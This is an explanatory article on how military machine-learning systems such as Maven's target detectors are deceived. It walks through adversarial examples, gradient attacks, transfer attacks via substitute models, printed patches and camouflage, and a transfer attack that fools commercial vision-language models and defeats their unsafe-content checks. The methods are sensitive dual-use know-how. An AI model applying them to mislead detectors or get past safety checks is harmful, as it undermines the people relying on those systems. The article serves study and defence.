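# Deceivable AI in defence: how military machine learning is fooled, and what that means for autonomous weapons and human oversight

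## Machine learning in armed forces and what it means to deceive it

Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers supply examples and a program derives the rules from them. Armed forces use it to find vehicles in drone video, steer drones in the last seconds of flight, sort intelligence and draft plans. Because nobody wrote the rules down, nobody can list in advance all the conditions under which they fail, and an opponent can search for those conditions. A machine-learning component is the part of a larger system that gets its behaviour from data. It is deceivable if an opponent can cause it to give a wrong output that the opponent chose or benefits from. "Deceive" is a figure of speech, since a model has no beliefs that could be false. The opponent causes the wrong output by changing the input or the training examples.

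### What a detector learns and what it reports

An image model is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers collect images in which people have boxed and labelled objects such as "truck", "tank" or "bus". A program runs an image through the formula, compares the result with the human label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times. The trained model fits the examples, but nothing in the procedure makes it rely on the features a person would look for. If most of the trucks in the training images stood on roads, a strip of road may raise the score for "truck", and will still do so once the model is in service.

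An object detector is a model that locates and labels objects in an image. For each video frame, it outputs a list of detections, each with four box coordinates, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score such as 0.94. Engineers choose a threshold, say 0.5, below which no box appears on the screen. Lowering the threshold reduces missed trucks but increases false alarms.

The 0.94 looks like a 94% chance of being right, and it isn't one. Many models compute it by giving each label a raw score z and then dividing e^z for that label by the sum of e^z over all labels. Suppose a model knows only trucks, tanks and buses, and someone shows it a combine harvester. If the raw scores come out as 4 for truck, 1 for tank and 0 for bus, the formula gives "truck" a confidence of about 0.94. The scores have to add up to one, so the harvester has to be something on the list. (Designers can add a "none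 of these" label or score each label separately. That removes the forced choice, but the number still only measures how strongly the image triggers whatever the weights associate with trucks.)

Engineers can check a model's scores by taking all the test images that scored near 0.9 and counting how many labels were right. If about nine in ten were, the model is calibrated, but only for images like those in the test. Calibration can fail even when every truck looks familiar, because the share of trucks that are military may differ. Take a detector that labels 90% of military trucks as military, and also 5% of civilian ones. On a test set with 100 of each, it marks 95 trucks as military, 90 of them correctly. In a city with 10 military trucks and 990 civilian ones, the same detector marks 9 military trucks and about 50 civilian ones. Most of the trucks it marks are now civilian, although the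 scores look the same as before.

### What armed forces use it for

The best-documented military use of machine learning is target recognition in drone and satellite imagery, which began because American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. For comparison, the Washington think tank CSIS reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that in 2022 one analyst would have needed 85 years to go through a single day of imagery from the commercial satellite company Maxar. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to have computer-vision models do the first review of imagery.

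The recognition models are one part of that programme. Another is the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir in which people see what the models found and act on it. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, troop locations and supply data on a single map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting CSIS cites. A potential target appears in a yellow box. The user can select it, see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Before this, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, Project Maven's founding director Drew Cukor said in an interview that CSIS quotes.

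Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which proposes, ranks or describes targets while a person formally decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did the targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison measures efficiency, not how often the targets were correct. They also list comparable systems elsewhere, including Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and say China is experimenting with its own.

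Language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, arrived in Maven in late 2024. Users can question them in ordinary English, and the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes commanders using the combined system to generate target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and to rank them by strategic importance. Manson's figures, as GZERO Media (2026) reports them, are about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 after. The models have uses beyond targeting too. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes the AI company Anthropic as listing intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of its Claude models. (The Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute over contract terms, and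 OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.)

Small attack drones use machine learning for a narrower task called terminal guidance. Jamming often cuts the radio link during the final approach, when the pilot needs it most. The pilot therefore marks a target while the link still works, and an onboard tracker keeps the marked object centred in the camera's view and steers towards it. If something causes a tracking error after the link is lost, nobody can correct it.

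Air defence shows that autonomy and machine learning are separate properties. The American Patriot and Aegis systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note. They used expert systems, which follow rules written by people. Air defence began using learned models later, for instance to tell small drones from birds.

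An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Patriot in its automatic mode fits that definition, but Maven does not. The drone whose pilot marks the target usually doesn't fit either, because a person selects the target, but it would if its onboard model also chose what to hit. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons while there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means. The distinction matters for deception because it affects whether anyone can catch a wrong label. If a detector wrongly sends the label "truck" to an analyst's screen, the analyst has a chance to disagree, but nobody has that chance if the same detector sends the label to a weapon's guidance system.

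### From detection to strike

How much of a chance there is depends on which of American doctrine's two targeting processes is used. In deliberate targeting, staff have time to put the target into a plan or an air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up too late for that. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating the two with fixed and moving targets, because they differ in how much time is available.

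The deliberate targeting route is slow and involves many people. Central Command keeps a list of potential targets in Iran that goes back decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it, according to former officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Planners turn the target database into a war plan, and the operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders (Defense One, 2026). The air tasking cycle needs 72 hours of lead time. Reviewers check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly have a computer-vision model compare older and newer satellite images for changes. On this route, a recognition model may therefore never be used on the target unless a person asks for it. The site of the February 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was probably a target of this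 kind.

Dynamic targeting compresses the targeting process into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the list to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff. The targeting doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) adopts it. With a system like Maven, models and people divide the work roughly as follows.

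| Step | What happens | Where a model acts | Where a person acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Sensors pick up a possible target | A detector boxes and labels objects in the imagery | An analyst decides which boxes deserve attention |
| Fix | Staff establish where and what the object is | Software matches the detection with other data | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Track | Sensors keep the object in view | A tracker links detections from frame to frame | An operator redirects sensors if the track breaks |
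| Target | Staff choose a weapon and check the law, the rules and the risk to civilians | Software ranks the available weapons | A commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves the strike |
| Engage | The weapon attacks | Onboard guidance may steer the last stretch | A person gives the order and can sometimes call it off |
| Assess | Staff work out what the strike did | Models summarise damage reports and may propose new targets | An analyst judges the result |

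The second step, "fix", matters most for deception because it includes positive identification, the finding that an object is what the staff believe it to be. Italy places positive identification in this step in a note to NATO's joint targeting doctrine (2016). In the later steps, staff work out where the object is going, what to hit it with and whether the attack is lawful, and they mostly treat its identity as settled. Manson names "find and fix" as the part of the cycle that AI is speeding up, so a wrong label enters just before the steps that rely on it.

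Defense One reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. In the software, selecting can take only a few clicks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven in public in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes the commentary, "left click, right click, left click", which describes how a user turns an object on the map into a detection that moves into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, and the user picks one. The workflow proceeds in the same way whether the user checked carefully for an hour before clicking or did not check at all.

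### How fast fielding is going

These systems have spread very quickly. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, drove much of the growth. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, and Stanley credits Maven with helping to make that pace possible. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that since 1 October the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands covered.

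On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "programme of record", which is permanent and has its own place in the budget, by the end of September. Emelia Probasco, who studies the system at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the timeline felt aggressive for something that had grown so fast. A former senior defence official expected that the rush had left security flaws. Harper, writing eight days before the deadline, still described the change as ordered and due by that date. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing strikes.

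The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order issued in June, likewise tells all the national security agencies to speed up adoption and to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It also requires the systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the conditions they were meant for. That is a demanding standard for systems that learn from examples. The order gives officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review, so adoption was to accelerate before the common tests existed. It also gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

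On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to bring robotic and autonomous systems into all the services. The command does not exist yet. A new combatant command needs legislation, and the target for an initial capability is 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo adds that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has. The Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, according to *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (Xinhua, 2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

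### One truck, three kinds of error

Each of these systems will sometimes attach the wrong label to something, for example "military vehicle" to a civilian car. This is called misclassification, whether or not anyone caused it. What can be done about it depends heavily on the cause, as the example of an army truck shows.

Suppose the truck is driving through falling snow, and the training images included plenty of trucks in snow. In one frame the flakes happen to cover the outline of the cab, and the detector misses the truck. In the next frame it detects the truck again. This is random error, and checking more frames is a good remedy. If the detector misses one frame in twenty, and the misses are independent, it will miss three frames in a row only once in 8,000 tries. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller. A test on similar images also gives a fair estimate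 of how often such misses will happen.

Now the sky is clear, but the truck is a new model with a cab shape that appears nowhere in the training data. The detector labels it "bus". Checking more frames hardly helps, because the error comes from a gap in what the model learned and recurs for every truck of that type. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Testing on the old trucks does not reveal the problem, but once somebody notices it, training on images of the new truck usually helps. Whether an error counts as distribution shift depends on the training set, not on the object or the weather, so the snow would also have been a shift for a model trained only on desert images. Maven's training images leaned towards desert, and its success rate fell in other terrain.

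In the last case, the truck is a familiar type, but its crew has painted it with a pattern that makes the detector label it a bus or miss it entirely. This is deliberate deception. The error is as systematic as with the unseen truck, but here someone has chosen what it is and where it happens. A detector that is right on 95% of test images may be wrong on every painted truck, because nobody picked the test images to defeat it. Retraining on the painted trucks helps until the crew changes the pattern. The opponent can also use the method to make a dummy or a civilian vehicle register as a truck, so that the other side wastes a missile or hits the wrong target.

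All three look alike on the operator's screen, where a box is missing or has the wrong label, perhaps with a confidence of 0.94. The presidential order's definition of an AI incident sensibly covers both unintentional malfunctions and adversarial attacks, since the people who first notice a failure often cannot tell which it was. With access to the model's weights, or to a similar model, the crew can calculate its pattern instead of finding it by trial and error.

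## How an input is altered to fool a recognition model

Altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output is called an evasion attack, and the altered input is an adversarial example. An attacker can calculate the alteration using the loss, a number that measures the model's error during training. The loss is commonly minus the natural logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label. An image of a truck therefore has a loss of about 0.06 if the model gives "truck" a confidence of 0.94, and about 3.9 if the confidence is 0.02. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, whereas the attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

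### The attacker's problem

Write x for the image, a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and y for its correct label. The model f turns an image into confidences, and L is the loss. The attacker looks for the change d that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + d), y), where d changes no pixel by more than e

Here e is a small limit that the attacker chooses, not the constant in the confidence formula. A typical limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale that ordinary image files use. The limit is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still see a truck. Without it, the attacker could replace the truck with a photograph of a bus, and "bus" would then be the right answer.

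Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it. They found a hard-to-see change that worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Researchers had already shown in 2004 how to defeat the simple classifiers in spam filters, according to a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025).

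A limit on how much each pixel can change suits laboratory tests better than battlefield conditions. A truck's crew can repaint the truck as boldly as it likes but can't change the sky behind it, so the limit is on where the crew can make changes rather than how strong they are. The optimisation is otherwise the same, and the same kind of calculation produces printed patches.

### Ten thousand small pushes

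The simplest model that shows the weakness multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive total means "truck" while a negative one means "bus". The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, which is about two and a half brightness steps.

The best attack darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. If each weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and each pixel changes by 0.01, each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but ten thousand of them lower it by 1.0. An image of a truck that scored +0.5 now scores −0.5, so the model labels it differently.

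If the same pixels change by 0.01 at random instead, each still contributes 0.0001 but is equally likely to raise or lower the total, so most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n, here 100, so the total moves by about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The truck's score goes from 0.50 to perhaps 0.49. The aligned change moves the total about a hundred times as far, although it changes no pixel by more. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so for a million pixels it is about a thousand. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved a result of this form for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

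Real networks are also much more vulnerable to changes designed to mislead them than to random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, but designed to mislead the network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Testing a model on images degraded by random noise therefore gives almost no information about how it will perform against an opponent.

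### From one step to many

A neural network passes an image through many layers, so no single list of weights shows how each pixel affects the result. For any given image, however, software can calculate how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Together, these rates are called the gradient. Training already uses the same procedure to calculate how the loss changes with each weight.

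Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

d = e × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

The sign is +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on the linear model above. It is only an approximation for neural networks, but it was still effective. With a limit of 0.25, people could still easily read altered handwritten digits, but a network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 87% with a limit of 0.1. Raising the confidence threshold does not help when a network is this confident in its wrong answers, because false labels pass it as easily as true ones.

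The gradient is accurate only close to the image at which it was calculated, so a large step moves some pixels the wrong way. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the method in small steps, according to NIST, and projected gradient descent became the standard version. It starts with a small random change to the image. In each round, it calculates the gradient at the altered image, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. With a limit of 8 brightness levels and moves of 2, a pixel that started at 100 always ends up between 92 and 108. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used 10 rounds to produce altered images for training and 40 to test the finished models. Either number of rounds takes very little computation compared with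 training a network.

### Choosing the wrong answer

The attack described so far is untargeted, because any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and minimises L(f(x + d), t), which makes the model's output closer to that label. An untargeted attack is enough for a crew that only wants to stop a model from recognising its truck, but making the model label an ambulance as a military truck requires a targeted attack, which is usually harder.

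Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A detector considers many overlapping boxes at different scales, and to hide a truck the attacker must push the score of every box that fits it below the detection threshold. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) also report that detectors generally withstand tiny pixel changes better than classifiers do. This offers only limited protection, because an attacker can make larger changes. Their method recolours the whole vehicle to match its surroundings while lowering the detector's confidence. It cut a standard measure of detection accuracy by more than 38%, and it also worked on detectors that were not used in the optimisation.

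### What the attacker has to know

Everything so far assumes a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can calculate gradients directly. NIST says the main reason to study this case is to test systems against the worst possible opponent. But such access is sometimes plausible in war. A drone with an onboard model carries the model's weights, and an opponent who recovers the drone intact may be able to read them.

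A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge but may be able to submit images and observe the answers. If the answers include confidence scores, the attacker can nudge the image, see whether the score falls, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. Doing this one pixel at a time would take some 10,000 queries for a 10,000-pixel image; recent search methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to NIST. Even a bare label is enough. The attacker can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong. (Grey-box attackers fall in between. They may know the model's design but not its weights, for instance.)

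Many real attackers don't use optimisation. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-website detector, in which the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### Transfer, or why secrecy is weak protection

The attack that matters most against a secret model needs no queries, because an enemy cannot send a thousand test images to the Maven Smart System. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a different model and relies on it to fool the secret one as well.

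Szegedy and colleagues found that an input altered to fool one network often fools another. They built altered digits on one small network and showed them to another of a different size. Depending on which network the digits were built on, the other misread 6.6% or 20.3% of them. Stronger random noise fooled neither network. Altered digits also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, with no images in common.

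To succeed more often, an attacker uses several substitute models. The attacker gathers imagery like the opponent's, trains or downloads a handful of models, runs the iterated attack on their average loss, and checks the result on another model that was held back. A change that fools five models at once probably exploits something they share rather than a quirk of one. Satellite pictures of vehicles are on sale, and NIST notes that organisations increasingly build on models trained by others. If the opponent started from a public model, one of the substitutes may be closely related to the opponent's model.

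One serious drawback of transfer is that a crew relying on it can't confirm that the pattern works on the enemy's model until the drone arrives.

### Why the weakness exists

Researchers have disagreed for over a decade about why altered inputs fool recognition models. The disagreement matters in practice because the explanations differ on whether more data would fix the problem and on how much a secret model has in common with a public one.

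Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this vulnerability to near-linearity. Designers build networks out of almost linear parts because such networks are easier to train, so ten thousand small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output, as they do in a linear model. The success of a crude one-step attack supports this explanation. So does their finding that wrong labels persisted over a broad range as they changed an image further in the same direction, whereas earlier accounts had assumed that errors lay in small, isolated pockets. They also tested a very non-linear network that responds only near examples it knows. It still misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. Near-linearity would also explain why an altered input that fools one model can fool another, if models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. When a deep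 network and a plain linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against the linear account by examining the local shape of networks exactly. Many networks consist of a huge number of flat pieces joined at creases, and the linear account assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. The paper found that the line between them crossed many pieces, and that attack directions tended to cross more than random directions did. The literal version of the account is therefore wrong, but a looser version could hold if neighbouring pieces slope in roughly the same direction, because the effects of small changes to the image would still add up.

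Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models rely on patterns that are useful for prediction but fragile. In a two-class problem, y is +1 or −1 and g(x) measures how strongly a pattern appears in image x. The pattern is useful if the average of y × g(x) is above zero, and fragile if an attacker's small changes to the images can push that average below zero. Ordinary training rewards useful patterns even if they are fragile, so a model will use a faint texture that no person would notice if it improves accuracy.

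"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which researchers picked a random new label for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary model gave it that label, and then relabelled it to match. A person would see a dog marked "ship" and a frog marked "truck", with nearly every label wrong. The researchers trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on normal, unaltered photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The alterations were the only thing in the training set that could have taught the model what a ship looks like, so they must contain real evidence about ships that people don't use. In a harder version, every class was relabelled by a fixed rule, so that the visible object consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the model still got 43.7% right.

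On this account, attacks transfer between models because two models trained on similar images will pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network designs and found that those that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

They conceded that other causes might exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) have since distinguished two in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The team attacked one network and tested the altered images on copies trained from different random starting points. Some alterations changed fragile patterns that all the copies relied on, while others exploited a blind spot in one network's weights. Alterations of the second kind were easily undone. After ordinary flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, about 86% of a set of images built specifically not to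 transfer between models returned to the correct label, whereas 95% of standard attack images kept the wrong one. Very small changes tended to exploit blind spots, and larger ones tended to exploit fragile patterns. This is bad news for an army, because the attacks that work on a secret model are also the ones that survive a change of viewpoint.

The third explanation is a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple problem in which two classes form overlapping clouds of points. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), they proved that the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy stays constant as the number of dimensions d grows, while the number needed for the same accuracy under attack grows with √d. For 10,000 pixels, that means about 100 times as many examples, ignoring constant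 factors, and no training algorithm can avoid the need for this extra data.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far more training data can make a model harder to fool. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. They generated 300 million synthetic ones and trained models on attacked versions of them (adversarial training). Their best model classified 74% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The previous record was 71%, and the best models get nearly 100% on unaltered images. They project that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10^30 calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. People also scored only around 90% on the altered images, because about one in ten no longer looked like its original label. Part of the remaining gap therefore exists because the per-pixel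 limit sometimes lets an attack change what the picture shows. More data helps, but far too slowly to solve the problem, and few armies will ever have 300 million images of an enemy's new vehicle.

A newer explanation is that networks seem to store more patterns than they can keep separate, so the patterns overlap. This is called superposition. Suppose the internal signal for "truck" overlaps with 50 unrelated patterns by 0.05 each. An attacker who activates each of those patterns by 0.1 shifts the truck signal by 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25. Small changes add up as they do in the linear example, with patterns in place of pixels. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, showed in toy networks that more overlap makes a model easier to attack, and that training against attacks reduces the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image model, they could show only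 that such training reduces the overlap, because nobody knows how to adjust it directly in a real network.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the fragile patterns: a model trained against attacks drops them, so it has fewer patterns to store and they overlap less. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also treats the explanations as complementary, which seems the most sensible reading. The evidence for fragile patterns is the strongest, because the relabelling experiment is very hard to explain otherwise. Under that explanation, keeping a model secret also gives it the least protection.

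### Large vision-language models

Models trained on a large part of the internet's images can still be fooled, as the tiny CIFAR-10 networks can. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked ten leading commercial models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They built the attack images without querying any of these models.

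Nie and colleagues used three public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, as their substitutes. For each test, they took one photograph to alter and an unrelated one as the target. Over 300 small steps, they adjusted the first until the three substitutes represented it internally much as they represented the target, changing no pixel by more than 16/255. Earlier attacks had compared only the final layer of each substitute. The team found that different models also resemble one another in the layers just before it, so they matched several late layers at once. They also switched off random parts of the substitutes during the process and penalised changes that worked much better on one substitute than on the others.

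On average, 77.1% of the altered images made a commercial model describe something close to the target scene. The older M-Attack, using the same three substitutes, reached 36.2%. With the limit halved to 8/255, the new method still succeeded 47.7% of the time on the six models tested. Another language model judged whether the descriptions matched, so individual cases are open to some dispute. On a measure that needs no judge, the share of questions about pictures that six of the models answered exactly right, performance also fell, from 50.3% to 12.1%.

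Longer reasoning did not reliably protect against the attack. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with extensive reasoning, presumably because the model was reasoning about a scene that wasn't there. The task most like target recognition was a yes-or-no check for violent, illegal or otherwise unsafe content. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

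AnyAttack, a method published as recently as 2025, fooled the same ten commercial models only 2.1% of the time. This should worry anyone who certifies such systems, because a laboratory that tested the models with AnyAttack could have concluded that large models were safe from transferred attacks, when the attack was too weak to expose their vulnerability.

Nie and colleagues edited image files directly, so the model received every altered pixel exactly as calculated. A truck's crew can't edit the files inside an opponent's drone, so it can only change what the camera photographs. Distance, light, viewing angle and compression can then distort any pattern the crew adds before the image reaches the model.

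## Camouflage, patches and decoys against military sensors

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to mislead a detector. In digital tests, such patches can hide most vehicles from the detector used to compute them. On real objects they usually work less well, and the result can depend on details such as camera height or which car carries the patch. Nets, dummies and odd behaviour require no computation, and armies have used nets and dummies for much longer than patches.

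### What gets lost between the screen and the field

Distance reduces a patch's effect the most. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested a square decal, two metres wide, on vehicles in a simulated city, using a virtual camera similar to that of a small commercial drone. The decal is about 71 pixels wide from 20 metres straight above, but only about 24 pixels wide from 60 metres, where its finer details blur. They had computed the decal to fool a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. Seen from nearly overhead, it defeated that model 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres, 18% from 30 to 40 metres, and less than 4% above 50 metres. The effect depends on the number of pixels on the target, so a longer lens would give the drone a clearer picture of both the vehicle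 and the pattern.

Viewing angle has a similar effect. A flat decal looks half as long from 60 degrees off the vertical as from directly above. Averaged over all heights, the decal's success rate fell from 29% within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than intended. A computed pattern may depend on its exact colours. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB replaced the colours of a computed camouflage with those of another camouflage palette but kept the shapes, and the camouflage lost most of its effect. An attacker can avoid the printing problem by allowing only printable colours from the start. When Shrestha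 and colleagues did this, the decal became stronger against three of six segmentation models and weaker against two of four detectors. Neither team tested dust, mud or fading, which would also change the colours.

A camouflage pattern that fools a detector in normal light can largely fail in low light. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, photographed a model car in several computer-generated camouflages. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. In normal light, one of the older camouflages cut the score from 0.91 to 0.23. In low light, it cut the score only to 0.82.

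Movement bends clothing and changes the view, and it gives the detector more chances to find its target. A camera that records 25 frames a second takes 250 pictures of a truck in ten seconds. If a pattern hides the truck in 80% of them, the detector still finds it in 50, and a few of those may be enough to draw an analyst's attention.

The last obstacle is that armed forces combine sensors. Coloured ink has no effect on a thermal camera, which records the heat a surface gives off, and radar responds mainly to shape and material. A truck that goes undetected in video may therefore still appear on the operator's map as a warm object or a radar return. All the experiments described below tested one kind of sensor at a time.

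### Computing a pattern for many views at once

The usual remedy is to compute the pattern over many simulated photographs instead of one. In general terms, the attacker looks for the pattern P that solves this problem:

minimise the average of S(f(v(P))) over many views v

Here v turns the pattern into a simulated photograph with a random distance, angle and light, f is the detector, and S is the score that f gives the vehicle. As in the digital attacks, a program improves the pattern in small steps, but it uses a batch of these photographs for each step. This method, called expectation over transformation, produces a pattern that works fairly well in many views rather than perfectly in one.

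This compromise greatly weakens the decal. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate decal for each of 24 simulated images, with no limits on colour or detail. On average, these decals made the segmentation model miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single decal that had to work for every vehicle and view hid 6.5%, and one that also had to be printable hid 3%. Published pictures in which a small sticker hides a whole vehicle therefore prove little unless the same sticker also works on other vehicles and from other positions.

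An average can also hide views in which the pattern fails completely. To reduce this problem, Lou and colleagues had their program spend more time on the views where the camouflage performed worst. In simulation, this lowered average precision across six detectors from 0.097 to 0.068.

### Cars seen from above

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is rather old but still the most informative outdoor test on cars. The researchers had full access to the weights of YOLOv3, a common detector that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars, and computed patterns to fool it. They printed the patterns on paper about the size of an A0 poster, laid them on the roofs of three cars, and filmed from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They then measured the objectness score, the detector's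 confidence that a box contains an object.

For the street below the building, the digital test had predicted a 71% drop in the detection score. The printed patches lowered it by 66% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. For the car park filmed by the drone, the digital test had predicted an 88% drop, but the score fell by 79% for the blue car, 49% for the grey car and only 25% for the white car. A car that normally scores 0.9 would still score about 0.67 after a 25% drop, above a detection threshold of 0.5. The white car had been one of the best hidden in the street, so a successful field test in one place does not reliably predict the result in another.

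The team also tried three printed strips on the ground around a car, which would be convenient because the driver could park between them. On the computer, this was the better design in the street scene, with a drop of 81%. Outdoors, the drop was 57% for one car and 25% for another. Strips on the ground have to line up with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. Patterns computed with simulated snow, rain and fog were weaker than those computed without them, even when the test images also contained weather effects.

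In computer tests, random patches of the same size lowered the score by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park because they covered part of the car. Some of the drop outdoors must have had the same cause, but nobody knows how much, because Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison.

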